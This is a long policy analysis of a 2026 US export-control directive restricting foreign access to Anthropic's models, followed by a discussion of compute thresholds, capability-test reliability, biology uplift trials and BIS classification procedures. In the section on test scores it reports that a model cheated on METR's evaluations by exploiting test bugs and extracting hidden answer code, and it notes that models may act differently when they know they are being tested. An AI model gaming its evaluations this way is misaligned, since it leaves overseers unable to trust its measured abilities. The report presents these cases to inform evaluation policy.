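Section 4817 allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. To use it, Commerce has to show that a model is a technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some product, software or other technology. Instructions for casting a turbine blade qualify because somebody needs them to make the blade. Lutnick's letter did not identify what anybody needs Fable 5 to make or use. BIS had treated weights as technology when it wrote ECCN 4E091, but Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself that way. (The EAR's definition of technology does mention "models". The word has been there since at least 1996, so it can't have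 meant this kind.)

Section 4817 also requires an interagency review and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had done either (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. According to S&P Global, he explained that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments.

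Kessler's explanation seems correct for is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't resolve the question about section 4817. That section lets Commerce impose an interim control by informing a company that it needs a licence, so a letter is an acceptable form. But the section covers only technologies that the agencies have already identified through their review. If they never identified Fable 5 or anything that includes it, sending a letter doesn't meet that requirement.

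Section 744.22 avoids this problem. It lets BIS require a licence for specified transactions in any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce therefore did not need a control-list entry for the models, and classifying them as EAR99 would not have protected Anthropic. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis.

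Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that Commerce has often sent is-informed letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but that a letter this broad has no precedent. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

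Commerce could answer that a broad requirement is needed to prevent diversion. A Chinese intelligence agency would sign up through a front company in Toronto, not from Beijing under its own name, so a requirement limited to customers who admit to being in China would not stop the customers who matter. This is a fair practical argument, but as a legal argument it would justify too much. The agency could just as easily borrow an American's account, yet the letter did not restrict Americans. The same reasoning would also let BIS turn any rule about a few countries into a rule about all of them.

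### Whether answering a query is an export

Section 4817 and section 744.22 both apply to exports, re-exports and transfers, so Commerce can use them to control API access only if answering a customer's question counts as one of these. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, certain dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

Suppose Osprey's developer received a letter like Anthropic's. The table shows when it would need a licence under each reading.

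| What Commerce controls | A French engineer on a work visa handles the weights in California | A programmer in Toronto gets help with a spreadsheet | A programmer in Toronto gets a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Dangerous answers | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Any use of the model | Licence | Licence | Licence |

Model weights fit export-control law best because they are an identifiable thing that the developer can hand over. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them affects the developer's foreign staff and almost none of its customers. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might even shut out the researchers a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government.

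Lutnick's letter covered any use, which is the hardest reading of the rules to defend. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the rules deal with discrete transfers of an identifiable item, whereas an API is a service people can call at any time. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because a release has to reveal the technology.

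BIS also advised companies, in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting a customer use software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on the opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of rented computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

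Advisory opinions carry less weight than a statute or regulation, and BIS can reverse them. BIS also wrote these opinions before any cloud program could produce a new exploit on request. Still, if BIS now considers remote access an export, that implies many ordinary software companies have been exporting without knowing it.

Commerce's most direct reply is that if a Chinese laboratory can copy Fable 5's abilities through distillation, access might amount to releasing the technology slowly. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a programmer can reverse-engineer it into something like the source code. The comparison weakens Commerce's case, at least for foreigners inside the United States. Distillation also takes an enormous number of queries, so it would justify limits on bulk use much better than a ban on ordinary use by one person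 in Toronto.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by amending ECRA to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to Rozenshtein, but WilmerHale reports that it had still not become law in mid-November.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. That alone is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm powers an agency already has, and one chamber's vote in 2026 reveals little about what Congress meant in 2018. Stronger evidence comes from WilmerHale's report that BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed the statute to change. An agency can ask for a power simply to be safe, but the request weakens any claim that the power was never in doubt.

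### The government's best case

The government has a better argument if it treats the model's answers, rather than access to the model, as the export. Rozenshtein suggests how this would work. The EAR already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and they treat information necessary to develop or use such items as technology. If Osprey writes instructions that meet this description and sends them to someone in Toronto, the developer has exported technology, whether or not the customer saw the weights.

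On this argument, the older advisory opinions might not apply, because the developer of a model transmits the answer to the customer, while a company that rents out computing power transmits nothing of its own.

The argument does not easily support a ban on all use, though. Suppose foreign users send Osprey a million requests a day and 200 of the answers contain controlled information about hacking. The developer would need licences for those 200. To block the other 999,800, Commerce would have to show that the developer's filters could not be trusted to stop the 200. Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5's filters could be trusted in this way. If Commerce was right, a temporary ban on all use looks much more reasonable.

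Lutnick's letter names the two models but no category of answer, and it does not identify the controlled items that the answers would help somebody build. These omissions also weaken the case that the letter was aimed at the models' answers. Harvard Law Review adds that being able to get answers nobody has requested yet is only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Mayer Brown still considers it possible that BIS was targeting the models' offensive outputs rather than claiming authority over AI models in general.

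Kessler defended the directive by testifying that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he credited the assessment work to CAISI. Courts tend to defer to the executive branch on judgements about risk, but they have less reason to defer on what the word "export" means.

The government might have tried a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the Treasury uses for sanctions. IEEPA covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the Treasury's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud-based services. According to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA would have been an even weaker legal basis. The statute bars the government from controlling "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

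### The Legion lawsuit

The only reported court challenge ended before a judge ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, the company whose Canadian developers lost access, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, the company asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

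Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). This framing was sensible because ECRA exempts Commerce's export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. That claim would matter a great deal if the government had relied on IEEPA, but Lutnick's letter relied on ECRA and the EAR.

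Legion voluntarily dropped its claims days after Commerce lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a ruling on either ground. A company that drops a case this early can normally sue again, but Legion would need a new injury. An 18-day order can do real harm to a business and still end before a court hears full argument about it.

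(Anthropic's own lawsuits against the government are a separate matter. They concern the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. According to Harris and Cho, a district court permanently blocked one version of that label in August 2026 and an appeals court upheld another in September.)

### Remote access to chips

In November 2026, BIS extended its rules to cover remote access to chips, but not to models. The interim rule that removed ECCN 4E091 also added a control, section 744.24 of the EAR. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP of remote computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China.

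"Aggregate" means the exporter adds up the chips' TPP. Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 500 H100s to a company in Shenzhen. At roughly 16,000 TPP each, they come to 8 million, which is under the limit. If a linked site in Sweden rents the same company 300 more, and the two sites work as a single pool, the total is 12.8 million and the control applies.

The control also covers computing that a data centre provides "for" a Chinese company, and BIS reads this word broadly in the preamble, the explanation published with the rule. Under that reading, the data centre's customer need not be Chinese. It is enough that the customer is training AI models for a company in a D:5 country, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term BIS now uses for AI.)

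This comes quite close to covering API access. Suppose a British developer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway (16 million TPP in total) and runs its own model on them. Giving a Shanghai company a copy of the model would clearly count as providing it. If the developer only lets the company query the model, the words "providing SI models" could cover that too, but they could equally mean just handing over a copy. It is also unclear how much of the 16 million TPP would count if the company made one in a thousand of the requests. The chip supplier has an obvious reason to ask about this, and the rule makes suppliers responsible for learning about a data centre's customers.

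But the rule leaves much API access uncontrolled. Section 744.24 would not apply if the British developer served the Shanghai company from chips in Ohio, because the chips never left the United States. It also would not apply to a programmer in Toronto who works for a Canadian company. The June directive covered both cases because it applied to any foreign person anywhere, whatever hardware the model ran on.

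The legal theory also differs. A chip in Norway is a physical object that somebody exported, and BIS has long restricted what people may do with such objects. According to WilmerHale, BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs authorisation. The chip's owner can therefore make a controlled transfer without moving it, by renting it to a customer whose use is prohibited. Commerce can't make the same argument about Osprey's weights in Ohio, because nobody has exported them.

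A court might uphold the new rule for this reason, which would leave the advisory opinions on remote software intact. But WilmerHale also sees signs that BIS is claiming power over the service of providing computation, which would contradict BIS's earlier advice. The firm doubts that ECRA supports every part of the rule. If a court accepted BIS's wider claim, Commerce could more easily defend another directive like the one to Anthropic.

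Osprey's would-be customer in Singapore, a bank, no longer faces the list-based control on receiving the weights that applied under the 2025 rule. But the November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore (and also to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil) unless the recipient is American or has an American parent. A Singaporean bank might therefore receive its copy of Osprey but have trouble buying the hardware to run it.

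### Publishing the weights

Anyone who downloads an openly released model plainly receives it, so the question of whether a query is an export does not arise. The obstacle for the government is that the EAR does not cover published information.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used this exclusion to defend Fable 5, which was widely available. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had made only the service public. Hundreds of millions of people could query Fable 5, but nobody could obtain its software or weights. The exclusion is far more useful to a developer that posts the weights.

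It is less clear whether BIS could stop such a developer in advance. Suppose Osprey's developer plans to post the weights on Monday, and BIS sends it a letter on Friday requiring a licence for any export. On Friday the weights are unpublished and subject to the EAR. The developer needs a licence to post them if posting is an export, but not if it is publication, because publication itself takes the weights outside the EAR.

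BIS wrote a special definition for encryption. Under section 734.17 of the EAR, making certain encryption software available online for transfer abroad can itself be an export. Model weights have no such definition, and when BIS did control weights in 2025, it exempted published ones entirely. A letter on Friday would therefore have a weak legal basis. BIS could write a similar definition for weights, but it would then face free-speech objections under the First Amendment.

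Encryption export controls faced free-speech challenges in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in his favour. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint (a rule that people must get permission before speaking). They objected especially to officials' wide discretion and to the lack of firm time limits and court review.

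The decision is no longer binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case about programs he wanted to put on his website. Officials had let him export a printed chapter containing the code but required a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech. It did not decide whether the licensing rules were valid, and it accepted that courts may consider what code does when run as well as what it expresses.

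In those cases, neither appeals court upheld a ban on publication, and the one that ruled on the question struck down the rules. Tech Policy Press nonetheless treats the government's power to control intangible code as settled since then, which is probably right for private transfers.

Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than Bernstein's program. He wrote his code for people to read, whereas nobody learns an idea by reading a trillion numbers. The *Bernstein* panel also stressed that it was not protecting all software. But researchers do study weights to find out how a model works. The paper and source code that developers usually publish with a released model have a much stronger claim than the weights, so the government could more easily defend a restriction that covered only the weights.

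The procedure would matter as much as the subject. A licensing rule with published criteria, a deadline for the government's decision and a quick appeal to a judge would address the *Bernstein* panel's concerns. A letter like Lutnick's, with no stated reason and effective until further notice, would have nearly every fault the panel found.

After January 2000, people could generally post encryption source code if they notified the government where to find it. The same arrangement for model weights would raise fewer free-speech problems because the developer would not need permission. But it would not prevent a dangerous release, since the government would learn of it at about the same time as everyone else.

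### Whether Congress has to act

Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to write a framework with real standards and a defined process. Anthropic took a similar position on the day it shut the models down, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law by Congress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, along with protection against political favouritism.

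Part of the argument is about fairness. The four House members asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether their developers would get letters too. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler doubted that more regulation would improve security. According to S&P Global, he also said BIS could restrict the spread of a company's models if the company avoided the voluntary review.

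BIS could address many of the fairness complaints without new legislation by publishing a control-list entry that applies to every developer, as it did for model weights in January 2025 under the existing statute. A new entry could cover private transfers of weights abroad and to foreign engineers in the United States, and a court would probably uphold it.

Export-control law covers exports and foreign persons, so it does not create a general licence requirement for releasing a model. If Osprey's developer offered its API only to American citizens in the United States, BIS would have no export to control, however dangerous the model was. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. Once a developer can do so, an export order will no longer keep a model from the American public. A government that wants to approve models before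 anyone uses them would need a different law, and if that law also required a licence to publish weights, it would have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

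## Whether thresholds and tests sort models correctly

A new licensing law would still need a rule for deciding which models require a licence. Compute thresholds and capability tests both produce false positives and false negatives, but nobody seems to have published an error rate for either. Error rates would be hard to calculate because a dangerous model that is missed looks harmless until someone misuses it. There is better evidence on how each method fails.

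### Compute as a stand-in for ability

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many tasks, such as coding and search. Yet OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The exact figures are uncertain, but if Epoch is right, a training-compute threshold set between the two models' totals would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable GPT-5.

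Language models learn to predict text in pre-training, then learn particular kinds of work, such as reasoning through a problem, in post-training. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training techniques that let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer can now match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million and $2 million. If compute fell in line with cost, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

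Epoch didn't expect this to last, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute after eight months, and any further increase would add a lot to the total.

Ordinary efficiency gains are slower but don't stop. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale and estimated how fast training methods improve. Their yearly estimates were higher than those in earlier work, though broadly consistent with them. If the gain is threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched by one trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. About a month later, training an equally capable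 model would take fewer operations than even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Models are also shrinking. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35 per cent on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. (Size isn't the same as training compute, because a developer can train a small model on more data. Puri also accepts that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.)

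Lowering the threshold every year, the obvious remedy, would catch more ordinary developers. Puri found a similar problem with limits on the computing power people use to run models. He simulated disinformation, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns that used small open models, and each needed less computing power than ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt hospitals and call centres first. However, these campaigns are much less demanding than taking over a corporate network, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved small models capable enough to carry them out.

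Compute thresholds also produce false positives. Epoch notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used far more compute than most leading models without clearly outperforming the best of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that models for different kinds of data need vastly different amounts of compute, so a threshold chosen for text models may not suit any others.

*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU's threshold nor a revoked US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations covered the compute used to run a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can also stay below a threshold through distillation.

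### Compute as a first filter

Few supporters of compute thresholds claim that compute measures danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial filter. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". False positives are acceptable in a filter if they lead only to a closer look.

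The strongest point in favour of a compute threshold is that developers know their compute budgets before there is a model to test. The California report adds that there are fairly authoritative methods for counting computing operations, and that the data centre operator may be able to check the developer's figure.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes making compute the main threshold, which an expert panel would revise regularly. It argues that tests cannot cover every risk. This is a good reason not to rely on a single test, such as the American benchmark, which covers only hacking. A compute threshold doesn't require anyone to guess the danger in advance, but it can also miss a general improvement, as GPT-5 showed.

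Regulators could instead count "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training methods. If efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2028 would count as 1.8 × 10²⁶ in 2026 terms. This would keep the threshold at roughly the same level of ability. But someone would have to estimate the adjustment, and a company could no longer classify its model from its own records alone.

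### One model, several scores

Test scores also depend on choices unrelated to the model's weights. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the same model on the same day.

The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that presents the task to a model and carries out its moves. Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 35.2 per cent under the Standard harness and 96.7 per cent under the Provider Adapter. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

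ARC Prize considers both scores valid for different purposes. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for ranking them. A gate is supposed to establish how much a model could do for a capable user, which makes the higher score more relevant. If a gate stopped models at 80 per cent, the choice of harness would decide whether Astra passed. (ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but a tester has to make the same kind of choice in a hacking test.)

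People easily lose track of which score came from which harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9 per cent spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had itself published this comparison. With the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

Scoring rules can matter even more. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time humans need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

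| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest software work. That makes less sense in a hacking test, where finding a hidden file that the designers meant to protect may be the skill the gate should detect.

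Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

Outsiders know about these problems because ARC Prize and METR published their methods. The American benchmark for covered frontier models is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside experts can catch errors in it, and suggests that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, could check the assessments.

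### Ten runs or a hundred

Even if everyone agrees on the method, a model can pass or fail by luck. Suppose officials consider a model dangerous if it completes a simulated attack 30 per cent of the time, so they run the test ten times and flag any model that succeeds at least three times.

A gate that flags any model with three or more successes in ten runs will miss a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent about 38 per cent of the time. It will also flag a model with a true rate of 10 per cent about once in fourteen tests.

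The table shows what happens with a hundred runs, first with the same proportion required and then with a lower bar.

| True success rate | Flagged at 3 of 10 | Flagged at 30 of 100 | Flagged at 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | Almost never | 0.2% |
| 20% | 32% | 1% | 54% |
| 30% | 62% | 54% | 99% |
| 40% | 83% | 99% | Almost always |

Adding test runs alone barely helps classify a model whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold, because its result is about as likely to fall above as below. More runs do let officials set a lower threshold without stopping many safe models. With a threshold of 20 successes in 100 runs, the gate flags 99 per cent of models with a true success rate of 30 per cent and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of those with a rate of 10 per cent. With a threshold of two successes in ten runs, it flags 85 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the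 second.

The extra runs cost money. At UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, a hundred attempts on its simulated network could use ten billion tokens. They would give little evidence of how well the model attacks differently designed networks, so a tester with a fixed budget may do better to spread the runs over several networks.

Repeated testing also creates a loophole. If Osprey's true success rate is 30 per cent, it has a 38 per cent chance of passing the ten-run gate each time. If its developer submitted three equally capable versions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 76 per cent. Pooling the results would close this loophole, as long as the versions were similar.

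### From test scores to harm

In a hacking test, the model attacks a real or simulated target. Biology tests are less direct because a person who wants to make a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work.

Results from written and computer-based tests look alarming. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing failed experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, while recent models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87).

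Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The rest had only the internet. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

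Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is too small to suggest that AI made people worse, but so few people finished that the result doesn't prove AI was useless either. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 per cent. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

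Other results in the trial favoured the AI group, which did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, although this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62.

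The studies that produced the 4.16 and 1.4 estimates measured different tasks and outcomes, so the gap between them should not be used as a conversion rate from computer tasks to laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such estimates directly. Novices are also only one group of concern. A trained team might gain less in relative terms but be able to do much more with the help.

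The trial may overstate or understate the real danger. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they had only four hours' training in using the models, and someone determined to build a weapon could practise for months.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) gives another reason for caution. It re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The re-examination found that just 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the practical stage from 21 per cent to as much as 41 per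 cent. Those 29 may have been more skilled than the others, so the rest might not have done as well with the right materials. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

No one seems to have published a completed laboratory trial of 2026 models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer but small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The comparison suits a release decision because it estimates what Beam would add beyond Kimi K3, which people can already download. But nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection is in the early stages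 of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Estimating actual harm from a laboratory result requires another guess. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. They had expected a larger effect from the 2025 trial than it found, so their predictions about the next one deserve some scepticism.

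The evidence supports treating high biology scores as a reason to investigate a model, but not as proof that it would help a novice build a weapon. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer provide useful information and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones, so many of the easier questions no longer help identify which models to investigate.

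Laboratory trials take too long to run for every launch. An organiser of one trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the results of quicker tests mean. If a trial then found that a hosted model was more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer could tighten the safeguards. He accepts that this doesn't work for irreversible releases, such as open weights.

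### Compute first, tests second

A government could require tests only for models above a compute threshold. Suppose developers finish 1,000 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous. Fifty models exceed the threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe ones.

| Screen | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | Safe models stopped |
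|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for every model | 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 99 |
| Tests above the compute threshold | 50 | About 7 of 10 | About 4 |

The numbers are invented, but the trade-off is realistic. The government tests one-twentieth as many models and stops far fewer safe ones, but it misses about two additional dangerous ones. It could spend some of the savings on more runs and better harnesses for the fifty models it tests. Because developers know their compute budgets early, it could also book the testers before training ends.

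The second stage can't catch a dangerous model that the first stage doesn't flag for testing. If better training methods let developers build half of the 10 dangerous models below the threshold, the combined screen catches only 4 or 5 of them, however good the test is. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold and testing more models to make up for this.

They could also add other routes into testing. De Mooy would pair the compute screen with checks for major changes after training and for how the developer plans to release the model. A developer might have to test a small model that was distilled from a restricted one, trained heavily on hacking data or intended for release with public weights. Each extra route would catch some models that the threshold misses, but it would bring back some of the paperwork that the threshold was meant to avoid.

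The two-stage screen works best for the first model to reach a dangerous level of ability. That model is likely to be large, since models trained with more compute tend to be better, though GPT-5 was an exception. But Epoch AI expects the leading models' abilities to become widely available in less than a year, in open models that can run on a personal computer. Many of those models would fall below the threshold, so the screen would never test them.

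## How far classification rests on expert judgement

Even with a precise threshold, people have to decide what counts towards it, whether an unusual product falls under a control list entry, and what a customer is likely to do with the product. US officials have made such decisions about other products for decades, and their record gives some idea of how well people could make them for AI models.

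### Judgement inside a precise rule

Under ECCN 4E091, a developer had to count the work of generating synthetic training data if more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model. Suppose 6 per cent of Osprey's training data came from an early version of the developer's in-house model and 6 per cent from a later version. The rule applies if the two versions count as one model, because its share is then 12 per cent, but not if they count as two. The developer and an official could therefore agree on every figure but classify Osprey differently because they disagree about whether the versions are the same model.

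Physical products raise similar problems. Many control-list entries cover parts "specially designed" for a controlled product, but generally not parts equivalent to those in ordinary products. Suppose a manufacturer takes a valve from a civilian aircraft and moves two bolt holes so that it fits a military one. The valve works exactly as before, but someone has to decide whether moving the holes was a minor change. Under BIS's published procedures for classification requests, the departments of Commerce, State and Defense must all agree before confirming that such a part is not specially designed. One factor they weigh is "the insignificance of the changes in form and fit", so they have to judge which changes are insignificant.

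In January 2025, BIS added a procedure that let a company ask it to confirm that a closed AI model had used less compute than a developer would need to match the best open model. Models were to be judged by "an average of widely used benchmarks", but the procedure didn't list the benchmarks. Suppose one open model scores 90 on science and 44 on software, and another scores 78 and 62. The second has the higher average, 70 against 67, but an official who left out the software test would compare the company's model with the first.

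Intended use is even harder to quantify. The bank in Singapore might say it wants Osprey to detect fraud, and an official would have to decide whether to believe it.

### Who classifies, and how long it takes

Exporters make most of these decisions alone. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, companies shipped 0.4 per cent of US exports by value under a BIS licence and about 0.9 per cent under a licence exception. For most of the rest, the exporter would have concluded that it needed neither.

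A company unsure how to classify its items can send BIS a classification request covering up to six of them. It supplies technical specifications and recommends a classification, or explains why it can't. BIS's reply does not establish whether the item is subject to the regulations. To find out whether releasing the weights with a ban on redistributing them counted as publication, Osprey's developer would have to request an advisory opinion, which gives BIS's interpretation of the rules.

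BIS's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets a deadline of 14 calendar days for a classification and 30 for an advisory opinion. In fiscal year 2023, BIS closed 3,700 classification requests, taking an average of 201 days for each. Open models take about that long to catch up with closed ones on hacking tests, so by the time Osprey's developer gets an answer, people might be able to download a similar model.

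(BIS may have become faster or slower since. Its 2025 report gives no average for classification requests.)

Licence applications have a longer deadline because other departments review many of them. BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* allows 90 days, which is just long enough for a dispute to reach the president.

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
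| Those departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting department may appeal again | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting department may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

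BIS does not count the time it spends waiting for information from the applicant, or the time taken by some checks on foreign customers and consultations with other governments. A company can therefore wait more than 90 days without BIS missing the deadline.

BIS took an average of 38 days per application in fiscal year 2023. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* puts the average at 60 days in calendar year 2024 and 62 in 2025, while the number of applications processed fell by about a fifth from 2023, to roughly 30,500. BIS points out that 62 days is well within the limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

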